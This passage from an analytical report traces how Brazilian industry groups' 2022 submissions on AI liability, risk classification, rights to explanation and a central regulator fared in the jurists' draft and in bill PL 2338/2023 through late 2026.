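
Brasscom wanted fault-based liability, under which a company pays only if it acted wrongly or carelessly. It gave three main reasons:

- An AI system can involve a data supplier, a developer, a provider, an owner and a user, each with limited control. Brasscom wanted the one that actually caused the harm to pay.
- A system that learns can behave in ways nobody could predict. Harm may therefore occur even though every company took all the precautions it could.
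- AI is often one component of a larger product or service, so it may not be the cause of the harm at all.

Brasscom argued that strict liability would make companies pay for events they could neither foresee nor control, and would discourage investment. It gave no estimate of the effect. It accepted that the law should allow the burden of proof to be reversed in specific cases, so that the company would have to show it had not been at fault. This amounts to presumed fault, and would help victims considerably when the evidence is inside the company's systems.

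Reversing the burden of proof would not help the victims of the unforeseeable accidents that Brasscom described. Suppose a home water controller learns a family's habits, then behaves in a way no one could have predicted and floods their flat, causing R$50,000 of damage. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the family bears the loss because they can't prove carelessness when there was none. If the burden is reversed, they still bear the loss, because the manufacturer can use its test records to prove that it was careful.

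Under strict liability, the manufacturer could have to pay. That couldn't have prevented a truly unforeseeable accident, but the argument for it is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can spread the loss, while the family can't. If the manufacturer has 20,000 customers and one such flood a year, it could cover the cost by charging each customer R$2.50 more. Brasscom's own list of the purposes of civil liability began with compensation.

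Miragem argued for keeping strict liability in consumer law, where a claim depends on a defect and not on fault. A product is defective if it falls short of the safety or usefulness people can legitimately expect, and they are expected to accept only normal and predictable risks. Brasscom thought unpredictability could mean that there was no defect, but under Miragem's test it can be a sign of one. He also thought the law could presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise. He said weakening strict liability would go against the way Brazilian law had developed.

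Brasscom had a stronger point about the supply chain, since it would be unfair for a data supplier to bear the final cost when a hospital misuses a system. But the law can treat how companies divide the cost as a separate question from whether the victim gets paid. Brazilian consumer law already lets a supplier that has compensated a customer recover money from others responsible.

The joint statement was milder than Brasscom's submission. Its signatories wanted existing liability rules to apply according to how a company used AI, with minimum governance standards to help courts judge whether it had taken enough care. Existing rules include strict liability for consumer products, so the signatories were not openly asking for fault-based liability everywhere. Miragem also opposed a single liability rule for all AI. He wanted the new law to set criteria for applying each existing regime, which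 put him closer to the joint statement than Brasscom was.

Brasscom asked that a company's documented efforts to prevent harm count in its favour. Pacheco also thought they should, but wanted to make keeping such records a legal duty.

### A new regulator or the existing ones

The joint statement called any decision to create an AI agency premature. It also argued that existing bodies already regulated AI in their own sectors, and that a central regulator could duplicate their work and misunderstand what the technology needed. This argument had some merit. A bank's credit model, for example, already concerned both the central bank and the data protection authority, and a third regulator might give the bank conflicting instructions.

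ABRANET also preferred rules for each sector, with guides from the regulators responsible to fill gaps in the law. Brasscom opposed a central agency too, but proposed an advisory council with equal representation for government, business and civil society. The council would spread knowledge and let sectors compare experiences. It would leave regulation to the sector authorities, so it could not order a company to hand over records or change a system.

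Pacheco argued for a public authority at the 12 May hearing. He doubted that companies would invest enough in preventing unfair decisions on their own, particularly young companies with strong reasons to spend the money on improving their products. He wanted one body to set common risk criteria and decide what information companies must record, so that auditors could compare systems across sectors. More detailed requirements could still vary by sector. A central authority need not replace the existing regulators, which weakens the objection about duplication.

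It would also get regulators to agree on central definitions and standards. The joint statement's signatories wanted this but did not say who would do it. On 13 May, Gutierrez suggested a government committee to classify risks, which might have partly filled this gap. Monteiro said that supervisory authorities needed more capacity and autonomy to obtain information from companies.

Silvio Almeida wanted both legal rules and permanent groups, drawn from different disciplines and sectors, that would monitor AI and issue guidance. Commission member Bruno Bioni asked him whether a council representing several sectors, an idea already discussed in the Chamber, would be enough. Technical problems ended the panel before Almeida could answer, and the commission invited the speakers to reply in writing.

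## What the commission's draft and later versions of the bill did with these requests

Most trade groups wanted a short law of principles. The commission instead wrote a draft of more than forty articles, which included rights for people affected by AI, a list of high-risk uses, and fines. But the draft also gave companies some of what they had asked for, such as recognition of voluntary codes and a role in classifying their own systems.

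Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, introduced a bill based on the commission's draft in May 2023. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) thanked the jurists for the text, and a later committee report from Senado Federal confirms that the bill largely reused it. The article numbers and fines below come from the bill as filed.

### Requests and results

| Subject | What the industry wanted | What the draft did | Result |
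|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (art. 4) | OECD wording without automation (Brasscom), or a closed list of techniques (ABRANET) | Used similar wording, named two broad families of techniques and did not exclude automation | Partly met |
| Who classifies risk (art. 13) | The company (Brasscom) or sector regulators (joint statement) | Gave the task to the provider, but let the authority overrule it | Partly met |
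| High-risk uses (arts. 17–18) | No list in the law (Brasscom) | Listed fourteen and let the authority add more | Refused |
| Banned uses (arts. 14–15) | Bans only after weighing benefits in the specific case (Brasscom) | Banned three uses outright and restricted live biometric identification by police | Refused |
| Impact assessments (arts. 22–26) | Internal assessments (Brasscom) and caution about compulsory reports (ABRANET) | Made them compulsory, but only for high-risk systems | Partly met |
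| Studies by regulators (arts. 18 and 35) | Compulsory impact studies (joint statement) | Required them before new rules or additions to the lists | Met |
| Explanation (arts. 7–8) | No general duty yet (joint statement) | Gave a right to everyone affected | Refused |
| Human review (arts. 9–11) | An explanation instead of a review (Brasscom) | Gave a right to review of decisions with significant effects | Refused |
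| Liability (arts. 27–29) | Fault-based liability (Brasscom) or existing rules (joint statement) | Chose strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for others, and kept consumer law | Partly met |
| Supervision (arts. 32–35) | No central regulator | Created the role of central authority, working with sector regulators | Refused |
| Sanctions (art. 36) | Sanctions as a last step (Brasscom) | Graded them from warnings to suspension, with a ceiling on fines | Partly met |
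| Codes of conduct (art. 30) | State recognition of sector codes (joint statement) | Let the authority approve voluntary codes | Met |
| Sandboxes (arts. 38–41) | Supervised trials (joint statement) | Allowed them, but kept participants liable for harm | Met |

The draft would treat the retailer's CV-screening tool as high-risk regardless of the company's own assessment, because article 17 lists the screening of job applicants. Retraining the software would count as a safeguard but would not exempt the tool from the law. The remaining gap in rejections between women and men could also breach article 12, which bans systems that may discriminate indirectly unless the company can show a reasonable and legitimate justification.

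### Definition and risk

The draft defined an AI system as a computer system designed to infer how to reach a set of objectives, using machine learning or methods based on logic and stored knowledge. Its description of the system's output nearly matched the OECD wording that Brasscom had recommended. The word "infer" may exclude a spreadsheet formula, which only calculates, but the definition would still cover many rule-based programs. The academics who had objected to excluding systems that do not learn therefore got more of what they wanted than Brasscom did.

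The similarity to Brasscom's wording is weak evidence of influence. According to the Senado Federal transcript, the rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, told the 1 December meeting that the commission had drawn on several proposals, rules and international documents. The OECD's recommendations were also a common starting point. Both the commission and PL 21/2020 had relied on them, as Palhares and Villela (2023) pointed out in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*.

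Brasscom gained less from self-classification than it seems. The provider (the organisation that develops the system for the market or for its own service) had to assess the risk before release. Mendes called this simple, because the provider only had to check whether the system was on the list. The provider could not cite the system's benefits or its own safeguards to argue that a listed use was low-risk. It had to keep a record even if it found no high risk, and the authority could reclassify the system and penalise a false or incomplete assessment.

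Mendes said the commission had avoided an open-ended list of examples so that companies would know which systems were high-risk. ABRANET had asked for this kind of predictability, though it wanted case-by-case grading. The list included credit scoring, health care, biometric identification and access to essential services. It did not mention predicting customer complaints or detecting fraud in private companies, two of Brasscom's low-risk examples. Unlisted systems still had to meet the general duties on transparency, security and data management, whereas Brasscom wanted the law not to regulate them.

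Sector regulators got a much smaller role than the joint statement had proposed. Before adding a use to the list, the central authority had to consult them, hold a public consultation and hold a hearing.

The bans also disappointed some of the industry's critics. Article 14 prohibited subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit vulnerable groups in similar ways, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public bodies. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had also wanted to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition, but the draft classified predictive policing as high-risk and only required operators to tell people about emotion recognition. Police could use live facial recognition in public spaces only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. Mendes said that many of the suggestions for bans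 had come from civil society and academic researchers. His statement is more direct evidence of their influence than similar wording would be.

### Impact assessments

Companies had to complete an impact assessment for every high-risk system and send it to the authority. The assessors needed technical and legal knowledge and functional independence, and the authority could decide when they had to come from outside the provider. Companies then had to publish the conclusions, subject to trade secret protection, and consult interested parties when they updated the assessment. A public database would hold the published documents.

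This was much closer to the coalition's proposal than to Brasscom's, although part of it reflected, or at least resembled, Brasscom's method. Assessors had to record the system's benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the risk that remained after safeguards. But if a system could cause irreversible harm, they also had to consider incomplete or even speculative evidence, whereas Brasscom had objected to early regulation because it rested on forecasts.

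In its explanatory statement, the commission says it devoted a whole section to impact assessments because they were prominent in American and European regulatory proposals. Palhares and Villela also thought the preliminary risk assessment mirrored European and American models. Brasscom may have supported the same tool, but the commission had other sources for it.

### Explanation and human review

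The right to an explanation applied to systems at every risk level. Anyone affected could ask for the main factors behind a decision, the data and its source, and the way to challenge the result. The company had to answer free of charge, in understandable language, within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases. The joint statement had opposed this kind of broad duty, under which even a film recommendation could lead to a request.

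The substance of the right, however, resembled what Renato Leite Monteiro of Twitter had described in May. Article 8 covered the system's logic and the criteria for a decision, but did not list source code among the information a company had to provide. The trade groups therefore lost on a point where one of the industry's speakers had taken a different view.

The right to human review was narrower, covering decisions, predictions and recommendations with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone's interests. Because it included recommendations, a person could request a review even when the software had only advised an employee, whereas the LGPD's right to review was limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Brasscom had proposed letting companies offer an explanation when human review was impossible, but a company that proved this still had to find another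 effective way to re-examine the decision.

Brasscom fared better on everyday supervision. The draft included human supervision among its general principles but applied the detailed duties only to high-risk systems. Supervisors of these systems had to be able to stop them and had to know that people tend to trust automated results too much. Brasscom had warned about a false sense of safety, and the draft treated this risk as a reason to prepare supervisors.

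### Liability

For high-risk systems, the draft imposed strict liability on providers and operators (organisations that use a system in their work). Each would pay in proportion to its share of the harm, which met Brasscom's demand to distinguish between companies in a supply chain. For other systems, the draft presumed fault, which Brasscom had accepted only in specific cases.

A company could also escape liability if it proved that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable external event had caused the harm. Because the event had to be external, a company probably could not use this defence when its own system had learned to behave unpredictably.

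Consumers kept their existing protection, so the family in the earlier example, whose flat was flooded by a water controller, could still claim under consumer law. A business that bought the same controller might not count as a consumer, and the manufacturer could then avoid paying by proving that it had been careful.

Mendes told the commission that everyone had agreed to the text "without dissent". Palhares and Villela reported that members were not unanimous about liability, mainly because the subject was complex and other laws already covered parts of it. Both accounts could be true if members disagreed during the drafting and then accepted a compromise. According to a Senado Federal transcript of the final meeting, commission member Thiago Sombra described much discussion and compromise among very different people.

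### The authority and its powers

Mendes argued that a central authority was needed to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies met their duties. She said the hearings and submissions had shown that the choice for or against central governance was essential to legal certainty. The industry had also asked for legal certainty, but the commission concluded that providing it required the kind of body most trade groups opposed.

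Under the draft, the executive would choose the authority and could give the job to an existing body instead of creating a new agency. The authority would have to maintain a permanent forum with sector regulators and coordinate its work with theirs. This reduced the risk of conflicting instructions, though the authority would remain the central body for applying the law. It could also set lighter requirements for small firms and startups, as ABRANET had suggested.

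Private companies faced fines of up to 2% of their group's annual turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement. A group with a turnover of R$10 billion could therefore be fined at most 0.5% of it per infringement, so the cap favoured the largest companies. The authority could also stop the development or use of a system, even permanently, which could hurt these companies more than a fine.

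Under the draft, the authority had to consider a company's good faith, internal safeguards and previous breaches. This partly resembles Brasscom's pyramid, in which sanctions come last, but the draft did not require self-regulation to fail before the state could act.

### Codes, sandboxes and copyright

The commission's draft granted most of the joint statement's requests on codes of conduct. Companies and their associations could write codes, the authority could approve them, and joining one could count as a sign of good faith when the authority set a penalty. A code could add detail to the legal duties but not replace them. Mendes compared this with a similar arrangement already in the LGPD, so the idea need not have come from the 2022 submissions. The draft was vaguer on Brasscom's request to recognise international certificates, since it left certification procedures for high-risk systems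 to the authority.

Companies testing products in the sandbox would remain liable under the usual rules for harm to others, including customers.

On copyright, article 42 let research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries use works for text and data mining under certain conditions. Others could do so for analytical purposes if they had lawful access to the works and did not communicate them to the public. The mining also could not unjustifiably harm rights holders' economic interests. BSA, the software trade group, got at least part of the exception it wanted for AI training, while film studios and publishers got conditions that could limit it. According to the explanatory statement, several contributors had asked for a balance. This is unusually clear evidence that the submissions influenced the article, though it does not show which had the most influence.

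### How the commission explained its choices

The explanatory statement said Brazil did not have to choose between protecting rights and encouraging economic development. It argued that rights would protect the people affected, while clear duties and supervision would give companies the certainty to innovate. It described the rules as a mix of ex ante and ex post regulation, with companies helping to develop the details. It did not estimate what the new duties would cost.

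The commission's chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, said on 1 December that there had been a fear of doing too little or too much. Five days later he said he hoped the commission had avoided both. In his speech delivering the report, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he said the draft struck a balance and would regulate "without suffocating". He also listed the speakers, including those from Google, Meta and Brasscom, but did not attribute any clause to them.

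Cueva said the commission had taken every contribution into account, but this is too general to show that any one of them changed the text. European law may also explain much of the draft. *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, described the filed bill as largely inspired by European legislation. The explanatory statement insisted that the draft was not a legal transplant and should not be one, and cited the draft's attention to racism and inequality in Brazil.

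### Changes in the Senate

The argument over how much to regulate continued after the bill was filed. In its technical note on the bill, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that companies needed to build transparency and diversity into AI from the design stage, and that regulation could support innovation and productivity.

A temporary Senate committee then considered the bill with the other AI bills. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, reported in June 2024 on a group of bills that still included PL 21/2020, the text business groups had preferred. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024) lists a committee hearing on self-regulation and good practices for 4 September, almost two years after the jurists had finished.

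The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill drew nearly 200 amendments and that the committee approved it after a deal between the party blocs. The committee used a symbolic vote, which does not record how each member voted. The text still divided systems by risk rather than returning to a law made up only of principles.

On liability, the Senate moved towards the joint statement by dropping the jurists' special rules and leaving claims to the Civil Code and consumer law. Brasscom still did not get fault-based liability everywhere, because consumer law remained strict and the Civil Code also imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities. But victims outside consumer law lost the guarantee of strict liability for every high-risk system. They may struggle to use the existing rules when several companies have contributed to the harm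 and it is hard to see how the system works.

The Senate also reduced some of the duties that companies had opposed. It made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary for most systems and limited the rights to explanation and human review to high-risk ones. This addressed the concern about harmless systems in the joint statement while keeping the rights where a wrong decision can do the most damage. For example, a rejected job applicant would still have them because hiring tools stayed on the high-risk list.

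The industry gained less on supervision. The Senate kept a central coordinator, but gave that role to the national data protection authority instead of a new agency and gave the existing sector regulators a clearer place in the system. The maximum fine did not change. On copyright, the text moved away from what BSA had wanted by requiring AI companies to pay rights holders for using protected works in commercial systems.

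### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee reopened basic questions, and Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) listed the definition of AI and the advantages and disadvantages of different regulatory models as the first hearing topics. The committee also promised balanced panels. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), which had spoken at the jurists' hearings, counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

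The hearings did not quickly produce a new text, and Ribeiro had still not released his report in January 2026. On 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026).

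Meanwhile, the executive had sent Congress a separate AI bill. The text from Presidência da República (2026) supported certification programmes to reduce AI's environmental impact, and under it several public authorities would jointly develop guidelines to limit harm to workers. Brasscom had also made certification one of its main proposals, but for checking companies' practices more generally.

In July the Chamber put off its vote until after the elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as left in a regulatory vacuum, although they also had to adapt to strict new requirements from the electoral court. The delay gave Brasscom the longer wait it had argued for in 2022 but did not provide the legal certainty that ABES and ABRANET had wanted.

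On 1 October 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December there was no news of a vote.
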